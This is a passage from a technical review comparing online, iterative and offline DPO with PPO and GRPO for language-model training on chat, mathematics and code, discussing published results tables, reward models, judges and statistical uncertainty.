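The runs with different reward models are more informative because PPO's loss stayed the same. The 70B reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 53% to 58%, and to 62% with prompts from GSM8K's training set. On other tests it hardly helped, although it was much better at choosing the best of 16 responses. Training a 13B reward model on more varied data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse. A better reward model can therefore matter more than the entire measured difference between PPO and DPO, but mainly on tasks where the earlier reward model was weak, and its benchmark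 score is a poor guide to when this will happen.

### Predictions for online DPO and PPO with one scorer

If offline DPO trails PPO because it lacks a separate scorer, online DPO should recover most of the difference when it uses PPO's reward model. Swamy and colleagues argue that the reward model narrows the search to policies that are optimal for fairly simple rewards, regardless of which loss is used in the second stage. A better reward model should help both methods, and both should be vulnerable to its errors and to over-optimization.

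With a verifier, none of these methods has to learn a reward from comparisons, so the poor generalization of DPO's implicit reward should matter little. If PPO or GRPO still leads on mathematics or code when online DPO trains on equally fresh responses scored by the same verifier, the verifier cannot explain the gap, which would have to come from how the methods select pairs, weight prompts or assign credit within a response.

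Work by Shi and colleagues suggests that chat may be an exception. PPO could keep a lead there if reward models measure large, meaningful differences in quality that the policy is too small to reproduce. That lead should shrink as the policy gets larger.

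## Comparisons on chat and instruction following

A lasting gap between the losses is most plausible in chat, but chat results are also the hardest to interpret. No program can check whether an answer is good, so experimenters rely on human raters, a second reward model or another language model as judge, and the ranking of two methods can depend on which they choose.

### Iterative DPO and PPO in 2024

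Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a set of 170,000 human comparisons of AI assistants' responses. Offline DPO used these pairs directly. For iterative DPO, the model generated new responses and a reward model labeled them. A separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project, not used in training, scored the finished models. The supervised model scored 0.532, offline DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Iterative DPO achieved 78% of PPO's improvement over the supervised model, and offline DPO achieved 42%.

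The differences were smaller with GPT-4 as the judge. PPO beat offline DPO by 42 to 30, with 28 ties, and iterative DPO by 36 to 28, with 36 ties. If these are counts from 100 prompts, two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 36 to 28 about 38% of the time. Offline and iterative DPO each won 55% of comparisons against the responses that people had preferred in the dataset, and PPO won 57%.

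Xu and colleagues tuned PPO extensively: they normalized the advantages, enlarged the batches and let the reference model slowly follow the policy. On HH-RLHF, these changes raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718, though they mattered far more for code. Even the basic version, with a batch size of 64, outscored iterative DPO, so PPO's lead in dialogue did not depend on the extra tuning. PPO's fresher responses may still have contributed to that lead.

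Xu and colleagues' second dialogue test used SafeRLHF, a set of about 30,000 response pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B, with helpfulness measured relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset. Lower harm scores are better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harm | Safe responses |
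|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, all pairs | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| Offline DPO, without pairs of two unsafe responses | +2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| Offline DPO, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, after four rounds | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| PPO from the general supervised model | +1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO from a model fine-tuned on safe responses | +4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

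In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues reported a helpfulness score of −2.86 for offline DPO and +1.69 for PPO. The offline DPO model had trained only on pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, so its training didn't use the helpfulness labels. Adding pairs of two safe responses raised DPO's helpfulness score to +2.46, but the model also gave more unsafe answers. The choice of training pairs therefore explains much of offline DPO's low helpfulness score.

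Iterative DPO's low helpfulness is harder to explain away. It started from the model fine-tuned on safe responses, from which PPO reached +4.47. After the second round, 99.7% of its responses were safe, so under the original rule nearly every later pair should have been labeled by helpfulness. Yet helpfulness rose only from −3.27 to −2.96 over the next two rounds, while the harm score kept falling. The reward model that labeled the pairs apparently kept scoring cautious responses higher. This is evidence against iterative DPO if PPO was trained with the same reward model; otherwise, the difference may come from the reward models.

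### Online DPO with a language model as annotator

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran DPO fully online. At every training step, the current policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and a larger language model acting as annotator chose the better one. The method showed the annotator each pair in both orders and averaged the two verdicts to cancel any preference for either position. The policy was PaLM 2-XS and the annotator was PaLM 2-L, the smallest and largest Google models in the study.

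Human raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO on all three tasks tested. Online DPO won 64% of comparisons and lost 8% on TL;DR summaries, won 59% and lost 20% on helpfulness, and won 60% and lost 4% on harmlessness. Offline DPO learned from human judgments of stored responses, while online DPO learned from PaLM 2-L's judgments of new ones, so these results combine the effects of fresher responses and different labels.

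Guo and colleagues also compared online DPO with two forms of reinforcement learning on TL;DR. RLHF used a reward model trained on the dataset's human comparisons, while reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) used one trained on PaLM 2-L's labels. Raters who saw all four models' summaries side by side chose online DPO's 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and RLAIF's 3%, and declared a tie 26% of the time.

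Online DPO and RLAIF differed in how feedback reached the policy as well as in their learning procedures. PaLM 2-L labeled every new pair for online DPO, while RLAIF used a reward model trained to imitate such labels. The paper overlooks this difference when it concludes that, since PaLM 2-L supplied the feedback for both, only the learning procedures differed. In a control experiment, Guo and colleagues gave online DPO the RLAIF reward model in place of PaLM 2-L, and it still outperformed RLAIF. But with Gemini Pro, another Google model, as the judge, it won less than 30% of comparisons with the version that used PaLM 2-L directly. RLAIF won about 18% against that same version. Switching from reinforcement learning to online DPO with the same reward model therefore gained at most 12 points against this opponent, while replacing the reward model with PaLM 2-L gained at least 20.

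The size of the annotator mattered just as much. Guo and colleagues repeated the TL;DR runs with smaller annotators and used Gemini Pro to judge the results. The table shows online DPO's percentage win rate against each alternative.

| Annotator for online DPO | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS, same size as the policy | 35.8 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| PaLM 2-S | 46.7 | 52.5 | 63.9 |
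| PaLM 2-L | 82.1 | 82.4 | 87.5 |

With the smallest annotator, online DPO lost to offline DPO more often than it won, which suggests that a weak annotator can cancel the benefit of sampling fresh responses. Human raters scored this version of online DPO about the same as offline DPO and RLHF, with averages of 3.41, 3.46 and 3.38 respectively on a scale from 1 to 5.

Length accounts for part of online DPO's success with the large annotator. Its responses were much longer than those of the other models, and both human and AI judges tend to favor long answers. When Guo and colleagues grouped the summaries by length, online DPO still got the best ratings within each group. They also retrained it on the helpfulness task with instructions for the annotator to prefer short answers. Average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90, and the quality rating fell from 4.08 to 3.72, still well above offline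 DPO's 3.44. A stronger instruction cut the answers to about 40 tokens and lowered the rating to 3.26, below that of offline DPO.

The control experiment with a shared reward model is early evidence that DPO's loss can match or beat a policy gradient on fresh responses. It is weaker evidence about PPO, because the reinforcement learning runs reused the procedure of an earlier RLAIF study, and Guo and colleagues did not examine PPO's settings the way Xu and colleagues had. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that online DPO is a poor choice because its loss was designed for stored data and nobody has adapted it properly to online training. The paper proposes a method that learns from an AI judge's numerical scores without reinforcement learning, and reports that this method outperforms online DPO-type losses and online RLHF algorithms.

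### Meta's comparison of online DPO and GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in 2025. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The open reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses. DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, while GRPO used the scores of all the responses. Each run lasted 1,500 steps with a batch size of 32, or about 48 passes over the prompts.

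The chat runs compare the two losses under more similar settings than the group's mathematics runs do. All methods used a fixed reference model and the same learning rate ($10^{-6}$), batch size and limit on gradient size. Only $\beta$ differed, at 0.01 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO. Offline DPO also used the same scorer and began with the same model's responses, so comparing it with online DPO isolates the effect of the responses' age far better than Guo and colleagues' experiments could.

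Lanchantin and colleagues measured the results on two benchmarks, using both GPT-4-1106 and the later GPT-4o as judges for each. AlpacaEval 2.0 reports how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed GPT-4 model, after a statistical adjustment for length. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on harder prompts.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | Average |
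|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 42.3 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 | 61.3 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 61.9 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 60.9 |

The two middle column headings appear to be swapped in the published table, so this table switches them back. According to the paper's caption, AlpacaEval scores have standard errors and Arena-Hard scores have 95% intervals, but under the printed headings one column of each benchmark has the wrong kind of error. Swapping the headings fixes this and makes the GPT-4o scores match those the paper gives elsewhere for the same models. It also changes the average improvement of online over offline DPO from 56.6% to 57.8% on AlpacaEval and from 45.6% to 44.4% on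 Arena-Hard.

Online DPO beat GRPO in three of the four comparisons and lost the fourth. Its average lead was 3.2 points, compared with 21.8 points over offline DPO, so under these conditions using fresh responses mattered about seven times as much as the choice between the DPO and GRPO losses. Semi-online DPO with $s=5$ or $s=10$ also scored slightly higher on average than GRPO, so the responses didn't need to be completely fresh. However, Lanchantin and colleagues found $s=100$ too unstable with their chat settings.

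GRPO also used the size of Athene's score differences, which DPO ignored. If those sizes reflected real differences in quality and ignoring them hurt DPO, GRPO should have outperformed it. GRPO did so only on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. This suggests that the benefit of graded scores is small with an ordinary open reward model, although noise in the reward model could have hidden a benefit.

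### How firm online DPO's lead is

Some of these differences are large relative to the published errors. On AlpacaEval with GPT-4-1106, online DPO leads GRPO by about five standard errors, and neither pair of Arena-Hard intervals overlaps. But these errors cover only the uncertainty of evaluating a finished model, not how much the results would change if someone trained the same model again.

The three DPO runs with frequent updates give a rough idea of that variation, since they differ only in how old the responses were. Their scores span 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with GPT-4-1106 as the judge and 4.3 with GPT-4o. On Arena-Hard, they span 1.3 and 7.4 points. The run with $s=10$ beat the one with $s=5$ on AlpacaEval under both judges, even though the fresher data in the $s=5$ run should have helped. The gap between GRPO and online DPO is larger than these ranges under GPT-4-1106 but falls within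 them under GPT-4o. Online DPO's lead with one judge and GRPO's lead with the other are therefore not good evidence that either loss is better.

Changing the judge from GPT-4-1106 to GPT-4o affected scores more than changing the training method from DPO to GRPO. On AlpacaEval, online DPO improved on the starting model by 55.8 points with GPT-4-1106 as judge and by 30.8 with GPT-4o. On Arena-Hard, switching to GPT-4o lowered online DPO's score by 9.7 points and that of semi-online DPO with $s=10$ by 16.4, but GRPO's by only 0.7. The DPO models may have learned some trait that GPT-4-1106 scores more highly than GPT-4o does. Style is an obvious candidate, but the scores can't confirm this.

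These scores are an unreliable measure of overall ability for other reasons too. With GPT-4o as judge, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with online DPO scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, without further training, scored only 43.5. Yet the smaller model's accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, had dropped from 47.4% to 35.0% during training. Arena-Hard gave a more plausible ranking, with 50.4 for the smaller model and 56.4 for the larger one.

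Athene-RM-8B tends to give long answers higher scores, and responses grew longer during online and semi-online training. To counter this, Lanchantin and colleagues tested the checkpoint from each run with the highest length-normalized Athene score on about 470 held-out prompts. AlpacaEval also adjusts for length. Neither measure guarantees that models trained with the two losses exploited length equally, and selecting checkpoints by the training reward still favors any other qualities that Athene overrates.

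Choosing the best checkpoint also means comparing each method at its peak, so a run that improves and then collapses scores the same as one that reaches the same peak and stays there. This may favor DPO, whose training often diverged suddenly, according to Lanchantin and colleagues. A developer who has to fix the length of a run in advance could therefore see a smaller advantage for online DPO, or none.

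A shared learning rate also does not guarantee equal tuning. The two losses weight their gradients differently, so a common limit on gradient size can clip one method's gradients more often than the other's. Lanchantin and colleagues tried more variations of DPO than of GRPO, although mostly on mathematics. A dedicated search over GRPO's chat settings might well recover three points.

They also trained the WildChat online DPO model further on mathematics problems alone. With GPT-4o as judge, its AlpacaEval score rose from 62.8 to 71.9 and its Arena-Hard score from 50.4 to 62.3. They suggest this is because the benchmarks contain mathematics and code questions, on which a checkable reward helps. The Arena-Hard gain was about three times the largest difference between online DPO and GRPO under the same judge, although the extra training makes the comparison imperfect.

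### DPO and GRPO with two responses each

Liu and colleagues, whose *Humanline* method made offline training competitive, also compared the ordinary online versions of DPO and GRPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, with ArmoRM as the reward model. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from the policy and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones if their scores differed by more than 0.01. DPO used the two responses as a pair, while GRPO used them as a group of two, in which the advantages are always +1 and −1.

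Unlike in Meta's study, GRPO used no more responses than DPO, and the size of the score differences affected neither method. This design also removes GRPO's main strengths, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so it tests the losses better than it tests GRPO as developers normally use it.

Here too, both methods were only semi-online, because the policy generated data for 1,024 prompts at a time and then trained on that data for about 32 steps. Liu and colleagues found that this interval gave DPO its best results on instruction following and did not harm GRPO. The table shows their AlpacaEval results, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

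| Training | Win rate adjusted for length | Unadjusted win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 18.1 | 16.1 | 1,767 |
| Offline GRPO | 15.5 | 12.6 | 1,648 |
| Online DPO | 25.0 | 23.0 | 1,828 |
| Online GRPO | 25.1 | 18.8 | 1,529 |
| Online DPO with the *Humanline* changes | 26.8 | 23.6 | 1,774 |
| Online GRPO with the *Humanline* changes | 26.1 | 21.6 | 1,647 |

Online DPO's unadjusted win rate was more than four points higher than GRPO's, but its answers were about 20% longer, and the lead disappeared after adjusting for length. The adjusted scores were less than a point apart both with and without the *Humanline* changes.

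The tie could hide a true difference of almost four points, because the standard error of the adjusted win rate was about 1.35 points in similar runs by the same group. That difference is larger than the average gap in Meta's study, so the two results are compatible. The studies also used quite different amounts of training. Liu and colleagues trained DPO on about 10,000 pairs, each from a different prompt, while Meta's runs went through the same 1,000 prompts dozens of times. DPO did not fall clearly behind GRPO in either study.

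Liu and colleagues also found that the losses differed more when the data were old. Offline DPO beat offline GRPO by 2.6 points after adjustment for length, but the two tied with fresh sampling because GRPO gained more from it. They adapted offline GRPO from a method meant for fresh data, so its low score is unsurprising. The pattern still fits Noukhovitch and colleagues' finding that old responses hurt DPO less than they hurt policy-gradient methods.

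Neither Meta's study nor *Humanline* included PPO. Liu and colleagues write that online DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap with PPO, citing both Guo's and Xu's work. Xu and colleagues found PPO ahead, but they tested iterative DPO. Guo and colleagues tested fully online DPO and found it ahead of the reinforcement learning methods they ran. The clearest sign of a remaining gap is Noukhovitch and colleagues' summarization experiment, in which PPO narrowly led when all samples were fresh, though only with a 410-million-parameter model. For chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, these experiments support rough parity between online DPO and GRPO but don't establish whether online DPO matches well-tuned PPO.

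## Comparisons on mathematics with checkable answers

In mathematics, a program can check a final answer against a reference answer, so a judge's preference for length or style doesn't affect the scores. This makes the results easier to interpret than those for chat, but they also conflict more. Online DPO and GRPO tied in the Meta study, while PPO and GRPO beat versions of DPO that sampled new responses only between training rounds.

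### How a checked answer becomes a training signal

Lanchantin and colleagues used Math-Verify because exact text matching would treat 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. Each sampled solution gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the model writes eight solutions to a problem and three are correct, online DPO picks one correct and one wrong solution at random and trains on that pair, while GRPO trains on all eight. The group's mean reward is 0.375, so in Meta's version of GRPO each correct solution has an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.375.

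Neither method learns from a problem whose solutions are all correct or all wrong, because DPO cannot form a pair and GRPO's advantages are all 0. The Meta group estimates that about half of the mathematics prompts in a batch drop out for this reason.

A method without a group baseline learns even from groups where every solution is wrong, which seems to hurt it. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied plain REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. When every solution is wrong, REINFORCE makes all of them less likely, but nothing in the group points to a better one, so most of the probability they lose can go to other wrong solutions. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, leaving out all-wrong prompts raised the training reward considerably, while leaving out only all-correct prompts did little. Dividing by the standard deviation also added little.

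Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mainly because it ignores prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong. Subtracting the group's mean reward also removes these prompts' effect on training, but in their experiments that change alone did not raise the reward, which does not fit their conclusion. Whatever explains GRPO's lead over REINFORCE, DPO skips the same prompts as GRPO, so skipping them cannot give GRPO a lead over DPO.

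Among newer methods, DAPO filters out such groups, as *BFS-PO* (2026) describes. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) instead has a judge compare each group's solutions in pairs and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts. DPO could also train on these verdicts.

### The NuminaMath experiment

For their mathematics runs, Lanchantin and colleagues started from the same Llama model as in their chat runs and took problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection. They removed proofs because an answer checker cannot grade them, multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer, and synthetic problems because their reference answers may be wrong. Of the remaining 261,440 problems, they set aside 1,980 for validation and 1,980 for testing. Solutions could be up to 2,048 tokens long.

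They also tested the models on MATH500 and on AMC23, a set of 40 problems from a 2023 competition. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 50 solutions per problem, with the published standard errors in brackets.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
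| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

Taken at face value, these errors are small enough to separate online from offline DPO on two of the three tests. The gap is 3.2 points on the NuminaMath test, about four standard errors of the difference, and 5.0 points on MATH500, about 2.5 standard errors. AMC23 has too few problems to separate the two methods, since each problem is worth 2.5 points.

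None of the tests shows a clear difference between online DPO and GRPO. Online DPO is 0.6 points ahead on MATH500 and 0.8 ahead on the NuminaMath test, while GRPO is 0.7 ahead on AMC23. The NuminaMath test gives the narrowest 95% interval, from a GRPO lead of 0.6 points to an online DPO lead of 2.2. On MATH500, GRPO could be as much as 2.9 points better.

The published error estimates probably overstate the noise from sampling solutions and, as in the chat results, leave out the variation between training runs. With 500 problems and 50 solutions to each, sampling can shift the average by only about 0.3 points, so the errors of 1.1 to 1.6 on MATH500 look like the spread between single passes through the test. The scores of the three DPO runs with updated generators span 1.7 points on MATH500 and 0.3 on the NuminaMath test. GRPO falls within their range on MATH500 and half a point below their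 range on the NuminaMath test.

Group size affected GRPO more than the choice of loss did. With groups of four, GRPO scored 55.7 on MATH500 and 37.7 on the NuminaMath test. These scores were 2.4 and 1.1 points below those of the run in the table, which used groups of eight. Groups of twelve scored slightly lower than groups of eight on all three tests, by margins small enough to be noise.

Semi-online DPO with the generator updated every 100 training steps ($s=100$) had the highest scores on MATH500 and AMC23, although some of its training responses came from a model 99 updates old. The same interval made training too unstable in the chat runs. Those runs repeated 1,000 prompts and kept the reference model fixed, while the mathematics runs had over 250,000 problems available and updated the reference model along with the generator.

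Offline DPO kept its reference model fixed, so part of online DPO's five-point gain on MATH500 may come from updating the reference model and not from fresher responses. In the *Humanline* chat experiments, that update alone removed most of offline DPO's deficit. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because online DPO also won by a wide margin in the Meta chat runs, where every method had a fixed reference model. For mathematics, the tie with GRPO holds only for online DPO with an updated reference model. Without the update, the group found a greater risk that solutions would become very short and less accurate.

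### Changes to the DPO loss

DPO used only two of the solutions to each problem, while GRPO used the whole group. To test whether this limited DPO's performance, Lanchantin and colleagues averaged the DPO loss over every pair of one correct and one wrong solution. Performance was not substantially different from using one random pair.

This is compatible with GRPO's gain from larger groups because the two changes do different things. Averaging over pairs gets more training signal from solutions the model has already written, while sampling more solutions also makes more prompts usable. At a pass rate of 10%, a group of four solutions includes both a correct and a wrong one 34% of the time, compared with 57% for a group of eight. If having more usable prompts matters more, DPO should benefit from larger groups even when it trains on a single pair from each.

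Adding GRPO's loss to the averaged DPO loss also made no substantial difference, but this was a weak test. Lanchantin and colleagues first multiplied the GRPO loss by 0.01 or 0.001. By the paper's formulas, when four of eight solutions to a problem are correct, the weight from GRPO is then at most 0.02, compared with 0.05 from DPO at a margin of 0. For any one problem, both weights apply to nearly the same contrast between correct and wrong solutions, so the added term could do little except make the update larger.

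The last change added a likelihood term, which directly raises the chosen solution's probability. Earlier work on iterative DPO had found such a term helpful, partly because DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response as long as the rejected one's falls further. In the Meta runs, the chosen solutions' log-probabilities did not fall substantially, and the term did not help.

### Iterative DPO against PPO and GRPO

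Results from another open project favor PPO. In February 2025, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) described training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, and released the models as RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1*. Despite the name, the DPO was iterative, with solutions sampled in rounds. A rule scored several solutions to each problem, and the best and worst formed a pair. The project also tested reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), which also samples in rounds but trains the model to imitate only the good solutions.

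The table shows accuracy in percent on five benchmarks. In the last two rows, the model first learned from worked solutions in supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 12.9 | 16.4 | 30.2 |
| RAFT | 20.0 | 77.6 | 55.0 | 30.5 | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.7 | 76.8 | 62.5 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 47.0 |
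| PPO | 43.3 | 79.4 | 62.5 | 33.1 | 40.7 | 51.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 30.5 | 35.6 | 44.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then iterative DPO | 30.0 | 84.4 | 62.5 | 33.5 | 48.4 | 51.8 |

From the same base model, PPO beat iterative DPO by 4.8 points on average. Most of that lead comes from AIME, where PPO solved 13 of the 30 problems and DPO solved 8. Without AIME, PPO's average lead is 1.9 points.

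RLHFlow describes its DPO and RAFT models as comparable to PPO. The two averages of 51.8 in the table do not establish this for DPO, because that DPO model had supervised fine-tuning first and the PPO model did not. PPO might also have scored higher after the same fine-tuning. RLHFlow's model page gives neither the number of DPO rounds nor the computing time, so the results also cannot show which method improves more with the same amount of training.

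Xiong and colleagues, some of whom also wrote *Online-DPO-R1*, later ran a broader comparison on the same base model. They report tuning every method, including its learning rate and batch size. Solutions could have up to 4,096 tokens, and the scores in this table are averages over 16 solutions per problem.

| Training | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 23.6 |
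| Iterative DPO | 76.0 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 48.8 |
| RAFT | 77.4 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 79.0 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 52.5 |
| REINFORCE | 80.1 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 53.9 |
| RAFT with PPO's ratio and clip | 80.2 | 44.9 | 43.3 | 56.1 |
| GRPO | 81.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 56.3 |

GRPO beat iterative DPO by 7.5 points on average, the largest lead for a policy-gradient method in these mathematics results. Nearly two-thirds of that gap comes from Minerva Math, where GRPO led by 14.3 points. Iterative DPO still achieved 77% of GRPO's average improvement over the base model. Xiong and colleagues left out AIME because its results were too noisy for every method they tried, which is another reason to discount PPO's lead on AIME in the earlier project.

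The two studies are not independent evidence about DPO, because Xiong and colleagues ran iterative DPO with the code from *Online-DPO-R1*. Their DPO scores on the three shared benchmarks are within 1.4 points of those in the earlier study. They ran GRPO, PPO and RAFT in a separate framework. A weakness in the DPO code or in its round-based sampling would therefore affect both comparisons.

The RAFT results offer some evidence that the training procedure matters. On the three shared benchmarks, the earlier project's RAFT model averaged 48.9, about the same as iterative DPO's 48.5. Xiong and colleagues' RAFT used the same basic loss as the earlier version but drew new solutions after every 1,024 problems, and it averaged 52.3. Almost all of the gain is on Minerva Math, and the two studies may have sampled test solutions differently. Still, if a method that learns only from correct solutions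 can overtake DPO after a change of framework and sampling schedule, DPO's deficit need not come from its loss. Running online DPO in the newer framework would have tested this directly.

The Meta results do not completely rule out a similar gap for online DPO. On MATH500, iterative DPO's gain was about 13% smaller than GRPO's. GRPO gained much less in the Meta study, 10.7 points, so a 13% deficit there would be 1.4 points, which could easily fall within the published errors. GRPO gained even less on the NuminaMath test, where a 13% deficit would be about 0.6 points, right at the edge of the interval. The Meta study is therefore good evidence against a large deficit, but a modest one could become visible in longer runs that raise accuracy by 30 or 40 points.

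Iterative DPO has also done well against PPO outside mathematics. *Learning Planning-based Reasoning by Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (2024) continued training a Llama 2 7B model on new solutions to logical reasoning problems. A DPO variant that used scores for individual reasoning steps outperformed PPO trained with similar step scores, and GRPO also outperformed PPO. The DPO-based runs took less than 16 hours on four H100 GPUs, compared with more than 40 hours for PPO and GRPO.

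### Whether PPO's value function helps

GRPO's 3.8-point lead over PPO in Xiong and colleagues' tests is surprising if a value function gives PPO better credit assignment. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, offer an explanation. They estimated the true chance of success at each step of a solution by having the model finish the solution 256 times from that step. They then compared these estimates with the value function's predictions. The predictions were often far off, and the errors grew towards the end of solutions. Given five possible next steps, the value function picked the best one hardly more often than chance for most of training.

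Instead of using a value function, VinePPO estimates the value of each step in a solution by sampling nine continuations from the policy and taking the share that reach the right answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on MATH and on grade-school problems from GSM8K. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO that penalizes any fall in the chosen response's probability below its reference value. The extra continuations made each update slower, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger one.

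The VinePPO comparison leaves open how well online DPO would perform. All methods trained on 64 solutions per problem, but PPO received an extensive hyperparameter search, while DPO-Positive followed its original implementation. The evidence about PPO is stronger, since PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated values. Assigning credit accurately to individual steps improves training on mathematics, but PPO's usual value function does this poorly. PPO's main theoretical advantage over online DPO may therefore be small in practice unless developers find a better way to estimate values.

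### Longer solutions and larger models

No 2026 study appears to compare online DPO with GRPO on long reasoning traces or much larger models, or to compare online DPO with the stronger methods derived from GRPO. The 2,048-token limit in the Meta runs is low compared with recent training. In *Agon* (2026), the average reasoning trace grew from 6,100 to 8,100 tokens during GRPO training, and accuracy rose by seven points. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) allowed responses of up to 12,000 tokens in its GRPO and PPO runs.

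Studies of DPO on larger models leave out at least one part of the comparison between online DPO and reinforcement learning. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) applied DPO to models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters for formal reasoning that software can check. The largest model's rate of verified correct answers was 4.6 percentage points higher with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning, but that result does not show how DPO compares with GRPO. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters with both losses. It limited sequences to 1,024 tokens, used the same hyperparameters at every size and did not set out to test DPO on fresh samples.

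GRPO's results also vary widely between implementations. *LambdaPO* (2026) reports that the developers of DAPO scored 30 points on AIME with a basic version of GRPO and a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with the 47 that DeepSeek had published. That difference is more than twice the largest average gap between GRPO and DPO in the comparisons above, so a tie with the simple GRPO of the Meta study does not imply a tie with the best version. Some improvements to GRPO would not change the comparison, however, because DPO already skips uniform groups and changes to the clip have no effect with a single update per batch.

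Parity is more likely to hold for larger models than for much longer solutions. The gradient comparison does not depend on model size, and larger policies were more robust to old samples in the summarization experiments by Noukhovitch and colleagues. Longer solutions take more time to generate, which makes DPO's robustness to old samples more useful. They also make the decisive step harder to identify, but this affects DPO and GRPO alike.

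Length creates a separate problem for DPO because log-ratios add up over tokens. On average, a policy gives its own samples a higher log-probability than the reference model does. Suppose the difference is 0.01 per token. A solution of 8,000 tokens then has a log-ratio about 40 higher than one of 4,000 tokens, whichever is correct. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.098 if the shorter solution is correct, over 50 times the weight of 0.0018 it gives if the longer one is correct. For solutions of 600 and 300 tokens, the two weights are 0.057 and 0.043, so the effect would hardly have appeared in the Meta runs.

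GRPO's advantages do not depend on the reference model, so they have no such imbalance. A lower $\beta$ would reduce the imbalance in DPO. With $\beta=0.001$, the weights for the two long solutions would differ by only about 4%. Updating the reference model frequently would also help, because each update resets the margins.

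## Comparisons on code generation

Code generation, like mathematics, has verifiable rewards, which come from running tests. The published results that favor PPO most strongly come from this setting. Xu and colleagues obtained them in 2024 with Code Llama models, which are now several generations old. They concluded that DPO does poorly on hard coding tasks even when its labels are nearly perfect.

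### Iterative DPO and PPO on contest problems

Both benchmarks consist of programming-contest problems. On APPS, the PPO reward was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. The table shows pass@5, the percentage of problems that at least one of five sampled programs solved.

| Model and training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
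| 7B, iterative DPO | 20.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 7B, PPO | 29.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 13B, supervised fine-tuning | 33.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| 13B, iterative DPO | 33.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 13B, PPO | 36.4 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 34B, supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| 34B, iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| 34B, PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

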